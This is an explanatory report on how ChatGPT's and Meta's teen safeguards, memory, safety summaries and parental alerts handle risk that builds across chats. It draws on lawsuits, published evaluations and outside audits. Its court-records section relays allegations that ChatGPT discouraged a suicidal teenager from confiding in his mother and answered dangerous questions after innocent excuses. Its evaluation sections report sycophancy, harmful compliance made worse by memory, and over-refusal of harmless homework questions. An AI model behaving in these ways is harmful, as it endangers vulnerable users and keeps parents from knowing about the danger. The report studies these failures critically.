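Even a reviewer who can read three months of chats will probably do so only after the software has flagged something. If the software checks each of Sam's requests separately, it will flag none of them, and no reviewer will see them. The software's access to earlier chats therefore matters more than the reviewer's, but OpenAI does not say whether the software behind parental alerts uses them. The company could use its safety summaries to help decide whether to alert a parent, but its description of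 the alerts does not mention them.

Meta looks for chats that suggest a teenager may be at risk, using signals it developed with experts, but it too does not say whether those signals can come from several chats. Its reviewers check the chats its AI system flags, but Meta does not say whether they can open others.

Borderline cases raise a similar problem. Suppose a reviewer reads a boy's chat on 3 March and decides it is not serious enough for an alert, and a colleague reads another of his chats on 20 March. If the colleague knows about the first chat, the second may seem serious enough to tell his parents. Neither company says whether it records such decisions or shows them to the next reviewer.

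OpenAI also does not explain how its retention rules apply to alerts when a teenager deletes a chat. If its software checks messages as they arrive, deleting the chat an hour later would not prevent the flag. Under the most likely reading of the rules, a reviewer might still be able to read the chat, since OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete it permanently, but someone who looked for a pattern two months later would usually find nothing. Meta does not say whether deleting a chat removes its topic from the parent's list.

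OpenAI's description of parental alerts lists parts of ChatGPT that some alerts exclude, but it doesn't mention temporary chats. The alerts probably cover these chats, since OpenAI may keep copies of them for safety purposes. However, neither a teenager writing about self-harm in a temporary chat nor a parent relying on the alerts can be sure.

If a teenager is logged out or uses a second account, OpenAI has no linked parent to contact. It may sometimes be able to tell that two accounts belong to the same person, because when it bans someone for a serious violation, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI does not say whether it would use that ability to alert a parent about what a teenager writes in an unlinked account. Doing so could reach some teenagers who have left supervision, but it would also extend alerts to accounts they never agreed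 to link.

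## Court records: what months of chats showed

OpenAI and Meta explain how their controls should work, but not what a teenager in danger writes over several months. Lawsuits are the main public source of such chats, because some families have found them on their children's devices and quoted them in court. These lawsuits describe individual cases in detail but can't show how common such cases are.

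Court records are also more partial than case reports. Lawyers on each side choose which chats to quote, and there is no comparison group of similar teenagers who never used a chatbot. A teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to talk to a parent has no reason to sue, so nobody can compare the number of those cases with the number of deaths. If a teenager deleted all the chats, the parents may never learn that there was anything to find.

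### Adam Raine's seven months

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, used ChatGPT from September 2024 until he died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes a gradual change in his chats, which began with geometry, chemistry and the rules for new drivers. In late autumn 2024 he wrote about loneliness and feeling nothing, and in December he told ChatGPT that he found the thought of suicide calming, though he said he never acted on such thoughts. By 10 March 2025 he was writing that he often fantasised about killing himself and had taken steps towards it. He then told ChatGPT about several attempts, the first on 22 March.

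According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software, which scores text and images for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

The Raines present these figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but that is uncertain. They filed the complaint at the start of the case, before they would normally have had OpenAI's internal records. They also attribute at least one score to the Moderation API, a tool OpenAI offers to outside developers, so their lawyers may have run the chats through it themselves. If so, the figures show what OpenAI could have detected, not necessarily what it did detect.

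Every one of Sam's requests looked ordinary, but many of Adam's messages were alarming on their own. A reviewer who saw only one of his March chats would have had enough to act on. The longer record also shows how quickly things were getting worse.

The last photograph he sent, on the morning he died, scored 0% for self-harm, although anyone who had read the previous month's chats would have understood it at once. His messages around the photograph were more explicit, so a system that considered that whole chat might also have caught it.

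The Raines allege that OpenAI neither stopped their son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT nor notified his parents. They found the chats when they searched his devices after his death. In March, Adam had told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts, and when he described a difficult talk with his mother, it advised him not to open up to her for now.

### What the Raines allege about memory

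ChatGPT's memory was on by default, and Adam left it on. The Raines allege that ChatGPT stored his values, tastes and beliefs and used them to seem like a confidant who understood him better than any person could. They also allege that OpenAI programmed GPT-4o to ignore the evidence that had built up and to assume innocent intent each time.

These allegations are compatible if OpenAI used memory to personalise replies but not to judge danger. That is probably the worst combination for a parent, because the chatbot would feel more familiar to a teenager over time without getting better at recognising when the teenager is in danger.

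The Raines also had a legal reason to stress memory. US law has long protected internet companies from many claims over what other people post. Plaintiffs now argue that design features such as persistent memory fall outside that protection, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

The Raines' second allegation, that ChatGPT had the full history of Adam's suicidal thoughts on 21 March, may overstate what the model received. OpenAI did not let ChatGPT draw on past chats beyond saved memories until 10 April, the day before he died. Until then, a new chat would have begun with his saved memories and little else, so the model had the full history only if Adam was still in the same thread or the saved memories covered it.

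According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and had called it his "primary lifeline". That should have worried anyone who saw it, but it reveals much less than a record of his suicide attempts would have. In the final conversation, ChatGPT mentioned a date that Adam had earlier set for his death. It could have taken the date from memory or from earlier in the same chat, and the messages the Raines quote don't show which.

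### OpenAI's answer in court

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT that people around him had ignored his requests for help, and had described risk factors that began years before he first used it.

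OpenAI also argued that Adam broke its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot as it was programmed to act.

Adam's earlier history raises a serious question about causation, and the two sides agree on part of that history. The complaint quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. A court could accept that and still find that ChatGPT made things worse, but chat logs alone can't show what would have happened without it.

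The 100 referrals help OpenAI less on the question of warning signs. If ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help that often, it was responding to signs of danger that often, yet apparently no one outside the chat was told. OpenAI had no system for telling his parents, and judging by its own account, recognising the danger does not seem to have been the main difficulty.

### Safeguards in long conversations

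On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which the Raines quote in their *First Amended Complaint*. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, after many messages over a long time, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

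The Raines point to test results that fit this. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-question tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The tests may also have differed in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

When a teenager starts a new chat, the model returns to a short exchange, where its safeguards work best, but it loses what the teenager wrote before unless memory or a safety summary supplies it. A new chat therefore helps with the problem of long conversations but makes a pattern across many chats harder to detect. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that the company was working on safeguards that would keep working in long conversations and across several chats.

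When Adam was using ChatGPT most, he exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it, so some of his threads were probably very long. Turning memory off would not have shortened them.

### What today's controls would have changed for Adam

A safety alert would probably have made the most difference, because it is the only one of these controls that would have notified his parents. Adam was old enough for a linked teen account. His December message might not have met OpenAI's threshold of acute distress, since he said he never acted on the thoughts, but the messages of 10 March surely should have. If Adam had kept the accounts linked, an alert that day would have reached the Raines a month before he died, and they would have known to ask him what was wrong.

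Turning memory off would have changed little except what the model received. ChatGPT's replies might have felt less intimate, but the moderation software scored messages individually and would have flagged the same ones. Adam's case therefore gives little reason to think that a parent would hide this kind of danger by turning memory off. It also doesn't show that doing so would have weakened his attachment.

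Safety summaries could have helped particularly on 21 March, when ChatGPT at first resisted answering a dangerous question, then answered it after Adam gave an innocent explanation. A note of what he had written 11 days earlier would have made that explanation very hard to believe.

### A later case, after parental controls

OpenAI had offered parental controls for six months when Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. His parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, and LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT occasionally for homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he started reading Marcus Aurelius and asked whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and reinforced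 troubling ideas about life and death, even though it had information that he was 15.

He sent the explicit message at about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March and died 23 days later. His parents say nobody warned them.

The 30 March message was visible in one chat and is the kind that safety alerts exist to catch. It is unclear whether Mathias had a linked teen account. If he did, the alert system seems to have failed on a fairly plain case. If he didn't, OpenAI would have had no parent to contact, even with better detection.

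The earlier drift is much harder to judge. Many 15-year-olds read Nietzsche without coming to harm, and a parent who saw a list of topics like Meta's might have been pleased. Someone reading three months of chats in order might have seen the tone darken, but knowing the outcome makes that easier to see. According to the family, police named long exposure to personalised philosophical discussions as a contributing factor. "Personalised" could mean that ChatGPT used memory, or only that it responded to what he had just written.

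The family alleges that on the night he died, ChatGPT helped Mathias schedule an Instagram post to appear after his death. Without earlier context, this might not have raised concern, because scheduling a post is an ordinary task. The message from 30 March would have been good reason to stop and question the request. OpenAI described its safety summaries about three weeks after Mathias died.

### Where the cases stand

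In early 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Most of the people in these cases were adults. Two of the eight cases in the motion for coordination involved minors, Adam and a 17-year-old named Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, so a trial is probably some way off.

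A jury may never decide the facts. In May 2025, a federal court let the design claims go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case against the company behind Character.AI, but the parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were true.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints from two days in October. Eight state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, including to parents. The Habibs fault the company for doing too little with what their son wrote, and their lawyers expect the case to join the coordinated ones. A mother and her two children, by contrast, are suing over how much children's data the company collects.

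The court already has the most useful evidence in Adam's case, the transcripts of his chats. They should show how often he started a new chat and what ChatGPT still brought up from earlier ones. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the Raines had quoted the chats selectively and that it had submitted the transcripts under seal. By December 2025 the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

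## Controlled evaluations: does earlier context make replies safer?

Researchers can test whether earlier context makes replies safer by sending a model the same request with and without that context and comparing the replies. They can use conversations similar to Adam Raine's of 21 March 2025, though nobody can rerun that one to see whether a safety summary would have changed ChatGPT's reply. OpenAI reports large improvements in its own tests of its safety summaries. Researchers outside the company have mostly tested ordinary memory and long chats, and have mostly found that earlier context makes replies worse.

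### What a safety summary adds

A safety-trained model writes the summaries, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use them carefully. If a later request raises a serious concern, ChatGPT can calm the conversation, withhold harmful details or suggest something safer. Otherwise, the summaries should not affect its replies.

Suppose Sam asks for help leaving the band and adds that he won't be around for the summer concert anyway. A safety summary might record that remark. When he asks for help with the letter for his sister two weeks later, ChatGPT could then ask what he meant before writing it. Ordinary memory might have kept only that he plays the trombone and adores his sister, which would make the letter warmer but give ChatGPT no reason to ask about the remark.

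In the original example Sam makes no such remark, so safety summaries might not help him. The process OpenAI describes starts with a conversation that contains at least subtle signs of harmful intent, and a polite message about leaving a band contains none. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model that writes the summaries ever reads several chats together. If it reads them one at a time, it would probably find nothing to record in Sam's three requests.

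Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's network of medical advisers, including specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology, helped decide when the system should create a summary. They also advised on how much earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should consider it. Suicidal thoughts in March may still matter in May, but a teenager who has recovered shouldn't get wary answers about headache tablets for the rest of the year. OpenAI has not published the rules it chose.

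The table compares safety summaries with ordinary memory, as OpenAI describes it on its help page.

| | Memory | Safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| What it records | Preferences and details that may make replies more useful | Facts about earlier signs of serious danger |
| When ChatGPT uses it | When it seems likely to improve a reply | Only when it bears on a serious safety concern |
| How long it lasts | Until the user removes it or ChatGPT revises it | A limited time, which OpenAI does not specify |
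| What the user can do | Review it, correct it, delete it or switch it off | OpenAI describes no controls, and the memory switch does not affect it |

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI wrote test conversations that imitate high-risk situations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long single chats improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several chats, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The tests across chats used GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

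The single-chat figures are probably weak evidence about safety summaries, because a summary is unnecessary while the earlier messages are still in the model's context window. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT at the same time to detect warning signs within a conversation, which presumably explains most of the single-chat gain. Retraining may also explain some of the improvement across chats, but OpenAI does not separate its effect from that of the summaries.

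OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

### What "up 39%" could mean

OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the final one, so "39%" could mean a relative increase or a rise of 39 percentage points. If ChatGPT gave the safe response in, for example, 50% of cases before the update, a relative increase of 39% would bring the rate to 69.5% (50% × 1.39), and ChatGPT would still get about three in ten cases wrong. A rise of 39 percentage points would bring the rate to 89%, with about one in nine cases wrong.

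No rate can exceed 100%, so ChatGPT's starting rate was at most 72% if the 39% increase is relative, and at most 61% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the earlier version missed the intended response in at least 28% of these cases. The new version's rate could still be low, because a relative increase of 39% could also be a rise from 20% to 28%.

OpenAI has reported results more clearly before, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI could have accurately described this as a 14-point improvement, an 18% relative increase or a 61% cut in failures. Because it gave both rates, readers can see that 9% of the replies still fell short.

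OpenAI deliberately made the 2026 cases hard too, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use. A poor score is therefore less alarming than it looks, and a big improvement may prevent fewer failures than expected if cases like these are rare.

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a different test, in which a simulated user pushes a model towards unsafe replies about self-harm over a long conversation. In this test, 83.9% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies followed OpenAI's rules, rising to 96.7% after an update in June. The figure for the new GPT-5.6 Sol was 90.1%. OpenAI calls the drop statistically significant but says it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users.

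The next test came closer to isolating the effect of earlier context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, describes conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI tested the model on these conversations, first alone and then with what it now calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI charts the results and describes them as significant gains on every set of tests.

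### False alarms and teenagers

OpenAI has not published how often it writes a safety summary about someone who is in no danger. This rate matters because when a problem is rare, even an accurate detector may flag more people without it than with it. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

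Suppose a detector catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about seven out of eight flags would be mistakes. These two rates are invented, and OpenAI's may be much better, but nobody can tell how many summaries describe a real danger without knowing OpenAI's actual rates.

A mistaken summary does less damage than a mistaken alert to a parent, since it has no effect until a later request makes it relevant. Still, a girl who wrote a short story about suicide for English class might later ask about her grandfather's sleeping pills and get a helpline number instead of an answer. OpenAI's test of ordinary chats wouldn't catch this, because few ordinary chats include requests that a summary would make look suspicious. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI states in the Astra report that the model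 handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. But that result covers the model's behaviour in general and doesn't isolate users with a mistaken summary.

The accuracy score of 4.34 also allows for some bad summaries. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, as many as one summary in six could have received the lowest score while the rest were perfect, though it is more likely that many had small errors. The relevance score doesn't account for missing summaries, because graders can score only the ones that exist. A system that missed half of the dangerous conversations could still get 4.93 for the summaries it did write.

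Some of the uncertainty comes from disagreement among clinicians. In OpenAI's 2025 review, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians to rate transcripts of high-risk conversations between chatbots and simulated patients. Two clinicians who read the same transcript gave the same rating for the severity of suicide risk only 65.7% of the time. If clinicians disagree that often after reading the whole conversation, a short note isn't enough to determine how much danger someone was in.

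OpenAI doesn't describe its May tests as specific to teenagers. Its first tests for users under 18, published in August, suggest that self-harm isn't the weakest area. On difficult cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% for self-harm but 80.8% for eating disorders, up from 63.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The September model improved on both. Eating disorders seem a natural subject for safety summaries because they can take weeks to show in someone's questions, but the summaries didn't cover them at launch.

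### Memory, agreement and harmful requests

Researchers outside OpenAI have mostly studied memory used for personalisation, and many of them measure sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of good advice. A sycophantic chatbot could, for example, always tell a teenager that their teacher was unfair and that their mum is overreacting.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 American college students, who talked with a chatbot for two weeks and produced an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without a memory profile drawn from those chats, and measured how often the models avoided saying that the person asking had done anything wrong. With the profile, this avoidance increased by 45% for Gemini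 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't have to make a chatbot more agreeable.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues found much higher failure rates in *PersistBench* (2026). They gave 18 models a list of about ten memories of an invented user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. Half of the models deferred to the user's stored beliefs or self-image at least 97% of the time. Turning the memories off substantially reduced this sycophancy. In a separate set of questions, the median model brought in memories from an unrelated part of the user's life 53% of the time.

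Failure rates in everyday chats are surely lower than these, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for test cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any of three replies was bad. Models also differed a lot. GPT-5.2 brought in irrelevant memories in only 4% of cases, though it deferred to the user in 59%.

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that models gave more harmful replies when they had memories of the user, which is a more serious problem than agreement. They sent harmful requests to five models, first without memory and then with three harmless memories of an invented user's life. The rate of harmful replies rose by between 15.8% and 243.7% in relative terms, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9% to 31%. For requests about self-harm, GPT-4o's rate rose from 5% to between 11% and 17%, depending on the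 memory system, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%.

Guo and colleagues think the model misjudges the user's intent. In one of their examples, a model with memories of a user's hiking trips mistook a harmful request for a question about campfires. Adam had to give ChatGPT an innocent explanation himself, but here the memories supplied one. The effect was strongest when the memories and the harmful request were on similar topics. If that holds for newer models, a chatbot that remembers a teenager's low moods as part of who he is could become more likely to comply with a dangerous request that seems to fit them. A simple check for this mistake before the model replied reduced the problem.

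### What happens in long chats

The best models now handle risk well in conversations of moderate length. Vowels and colleagues ran 200 simulated patients through conversations of up to 20 turns with 33 models in various configurations. The best configuration scored 96 out of 100 for handling risk, and the worst scored 52. Nearly all the models recommended suitable help, but they were weaker at asking questions that would reveal how serious the danger was, averaging 79.9. However, 20 turns is short for a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night, and Adam at his busiest would have exceeded it very quickly. Each test also began with no earlier conversation, so the study could not show whether a model would use one well.

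Two evaluations found that chatbots respond less safely in longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that under persistent pressure from the user, safety fell as low as 15% in the longest conversations. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots that handled single messages about mental health well missed clues in longer chats like those teenagers have. However, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but OpenAI's result suggests that training can limit the decline.

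*DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) used real chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, because simulated users may not behave like people in trouble. At a point where the user expressed suicidal thoughts, a model wrote the next reply. When the model received 350 more of the earlier messages, the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is close to the opposite of OpenAI's result, because the model responded less safely when it had more information about the person.

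The model may have missed the danger among so many messages, but *Lost in Delusion* (2026), published two months earlier, makes that less likely as a general explanation. It compares conversations with the same rising distress, some of which also include delusional beliefs. Models detected the distress about equally well in both, but still endorsed delusional beliefs that were making things worse. When open-source models offered validation, 73% to 81% of those replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the others.

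*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a similar gap in GPT-5.1, which came to treat a user's experiences as a clinical problem but kept mirroring the user's way of talking. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake, labelling ambiguous early experiences as clinical and advising the user to disengage before it had explained much or helped the user test the beliefs. A teenager who gets that kind of reply after hesitantly describing such experiences for the first time might not bring them up again.

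### Why both findings can be true

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested models with the same past conversations in different forms. In each conversation, a user expressed a mistaken view, for example about whether an action was morally acceptable. The model later had to answer a question that it would get wrong if it relied on that view. When GPT-5.2 received the whole conversation, it switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of the moral cases. When it received only the notes extracted by Mem0, a popular memory system, the rate was 41.2%.

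The notes were short, averaging about 47 tokens (word fragments), and tended to keep the user's claims but leave out the chatbot's objections. The problem nearly disappeared if the user had admitted the mistake during the conversation. Adding the chatbot's side to the notes, or replacing them with a summary of the conversation, also helped. So a short record can make replies worse or better, depending on what the system keeps.

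Bensal and colleagues found the full history safer, which seems at odds with Moore's finding that more history did harm. However, the histories were very different. Bensal and colleagues used at most four turns from each side, and the chatbot often corrected the user. Moore used hundreds of messages, in which the earlier replies came from chatbots talking to people who were becoming delusional. A model given such a history may continue in the same manner. Adam's longest threads with ChatGPT were probably more like Moore's histories.

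A safety summary avoids some of these problems by design. It records the warning sign without the hundreds of friendly or indulgent replies that surrounded it, and ChatGPT is specifically trained to use it. Personalisation, by contrast, requires a model to work out what suits the user and favour that. The same fact can therefore have different effects. A note that a user "feels that nobody understands him" could lead a chatbot to offer itself as the one who does, or to ask whether there is an adult he could talk to.

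Other experiments suggest that a narrow signal can help. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), models received a simple score for how delusional a user's latest message was. With the score, delusional talk grew more slowly or declined as the conversation continued. The score came from only one message, so this doesn't test memory across weeks.

Companies can also make memory for personalisation safer, though sometimes less useful. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the memories that closely matched a question. With a strict filter, failures from sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%. But when a memory would have been useful, the models failed to make full use of it 97% of the time, up from 20%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that dividing memories by subject reduced the use of irrelevant memories across seven models while keeping the helpful ones.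 When a teenager asks for recipes, a chatbot could then take her peanut allergy into account without bringing up her exam nerves.

Safety summaries can fail in the same way as Mem0's notes, by leaving out context that changes the meaning of a conversation. If a boy asks about overdoses and then explains that he is making a leaflet for health class, a summary that keeps only the question will make ChatGPT's replies to him needlessly cautious. The accuracy score is the relevant one for this problem, and at 4.34 it is the lower of the two.

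It is also unclear how the two kinds of memory work together. A teenager with memory on may have both a personal profile and a safety summary, and the profile could weaken the warning, much as harmless memories did in Guo and colleagues' tests. OpenAI doesn't say whether memory was on when it tested safety summaries across chats. If a parent turns memory off, ChatGPT can still use the summary but not the profile. On this evidence, that is probably safer, at least for replies about self-harm, but OpenAI hasn't published a test of this.

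A controlled test would need teenagers' conversations spread over several weeks, some with a real danger and some that only look dangerous, such as a version of Sam whose family is moving to Australia. The harmless conversations would have to be as long as the dangerous ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which proposes a running risk score for conversations in which no single message sets off an alarm, describes an existing test set of 1,800 conversations that did not meet this condition. Every risky conversation had three user messages and every safe one had only one, so a program could get a perfect score just by counting messages.

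## Outside tests: do the controls and alerts work?

Researchers test ChatGPT's alerts by opening an account as an invented teenager, linking it to a "parent" account, sending worrying messages and watching the parent's inbox. Several groups have done this since OpenAI launched its controls. Some got alerts, often late, and some got none. When no alert comes, the tester can't tell whether the software missed the message, a reviewer dismissed it or the email wasn't delivered.

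### Which subjects produced alerts

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin compared alerts across seven kinds of risk: physical harm, pornography, invasion of privacy, health advice, fraud, hate speech and malware. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write questions that a child might ask about each. Software sent each question to OpenAI's model and kept rewording it, for instance by adding a homework excuse, until the model gave an inappropriate answer or 15 rewordings had failed. People then typed a selection of the questions into the ordinary version of ChatGPT, using a child's account linked to an inbox that the team monitored.

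For each session, the team recorded whether an alert arrived, whether ChatGPT gave an inappropriate answer, and whether it showed a warning or offered a safer alternative. The team also measured how often ChatGPT refused harmless questions close to a risky subject.

Chats about physical harm triggered the most alerts, but only intermittently. Chats about pornography and health advice triggered some, and chats about privacy, fraud, hate speech and malware triggered none.

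The lack of alerts in four categories is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI's alerts covered only self-harm at the time. Parents had no reason to expect an alert about malware, and it is more surprising that they got any about pornography. The missing alerts about physical harm are more worrying, but that category included more than self-harm. In one published example, a parent got an alert because a child asked about a dangerous science project. Some of the missing alerts may therefore have been ones that OpenAI never meant to send.

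ChatGPT also refused many harmless questions, including ones about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked, and it did not notify the parent. A 13-year-old who can't get an answer about puberty may decide that the subject is shameful, and her parents won't know to step in. Ersoz and colleagues suggest a summary for parents that includes harmless questions the chatbot refused. This would help some families, but it might mortify a teenager whose question appears in it.

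The audit used invented children, which is a weakness. Nobody checked the questions with child development specialists or compared them with what real children type. Two of the three published examples imitate children aged 10 to 12, who are too young to use ChatGPT under its rules. ChatGPT 5 also graded the answers, although people reviewed every answer it marked as bad and a tenth of those it passed.

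For risk that develops over time, the bigger limit is that this AI judge was given only the two previous turns of a conversation. Ersoz and colleagues left longer conversations with context carried across them to future research, so we can't tell from their results whether the system would detect a case like Sam's.

### How late the alerts came

Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers in October 2025, partly because alerts about suicide and self-harm frequently arrived more than 24 hours late. A Washington Post columnist also received an alert about a dangerous conversation 24 hours after it took place, according to a Greek retelling, LiFO's *ChatGPT*.

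In August 2026, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the company aimed to notify parents within an hour of a flagged message. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* also quotes her as saying that full-time employees review all flagged content first.

Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, published in October 2026, gives the most detailed evidence on whether OpenAI meets that aim. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September, after the teen version had launched. They used free and paid accounts, some linked to a parent, and most registered to users aged 13 to 17. They kept the default settings, with memory on, unless a test required otherwise. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

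The institute that ran the tests gets part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. Common Sense Media isn't a rival of OpenAI, but it campaigns for stricter rules on children's chatbots.

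The table shows how long parents waited in each test.

| Test | When | Time before the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post columnist, in LiFO | October 2025 | 24 hours |
| Common Sense Media, first assessment | October 2025 | Frequently over 24 hours |
| Ersoz and colleagues, two published examples | Published January 2026 | 4 minutes and 12 minutes |
| Common Sense Media, linked account, age 13 | July to August 2026 | 3 hours and 3 days |
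| Common Sense Media, another linked account, age 13 | August to September 2026 | Within an hour, twice |
| Common Sense Media, more than a dozen new linked accounts | After the August 2026 launch | No alerts |

Of the four alerts, only the two after the launch met OpenAI's target. That may be a real improvement, but the sample is very small. The Texas times are also hard to reconcile with the day-long waits of a few months earlier. Reviewers may have been less busy, or OpenAI may have handled those subjects differently.

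On the first 13-year-old's account, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for a crisis resource such as a helpline, yet the parent received two alerts. On the second account, testers sent 450 prompts, 251 of which met the same standard, and the parent again received two alerts. These ratios exaggerate the failure, because a message can call for a helpline number without calling for an alert, no parent would want 541 alerts, and the prompts covered conditions for which OpenAI promises no alerts.

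Criticism of the alerts' content is fairer. The later two alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, and no further alert followed either one as the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A father who reads such an alert on Saturday morning can't tell whether his daughter wrote the message an hour ago or the night before. If she is still writing such messages on Sunday, he may wrongly take the lack of a new alert as good news.

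When Common Sense Media tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a faster response, with a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes phone calls easier to arrange.

### The new accounts that produced no alerts

Common Sense Media also tried to find out how much a teenager has to write before an alert goes out. Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each to a parent account, and then played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were all explicit from the first few exchanges, but the parent accounts received no alerts.

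OpenAI objected that alerts can't go out until about three hours after a family links its accounts. Its spokesperson Eric Porterfield said that the testers "didn't wait long enough", according to KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several accounts past the waiting period had still produced no alerts.

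The objection is reasonable for the accounts that were too new, which shouldn't count as failures, but it doesn't explain the others. Common Sense Media doesn't say how many others there were, so the finding could rest on three accounts or on ten. In November, OpenAI still told Marketplace only that most of the testing "may have" ended too early (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). A list of when each account was linked and when each conversation began would settle much of this.

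It is also unclear whether the alerts were on when the eating-disorder accounts were tested. OpenAI announced alerts for disordered eating on 18 August but, according to Common Sense Media, didn't turn them on until 10 September. The group doesn't date this experiment, but one of its screenshots shows a free linked account on 17 September, which suggests that at least some of the conversations took place after the alerts were turned on.

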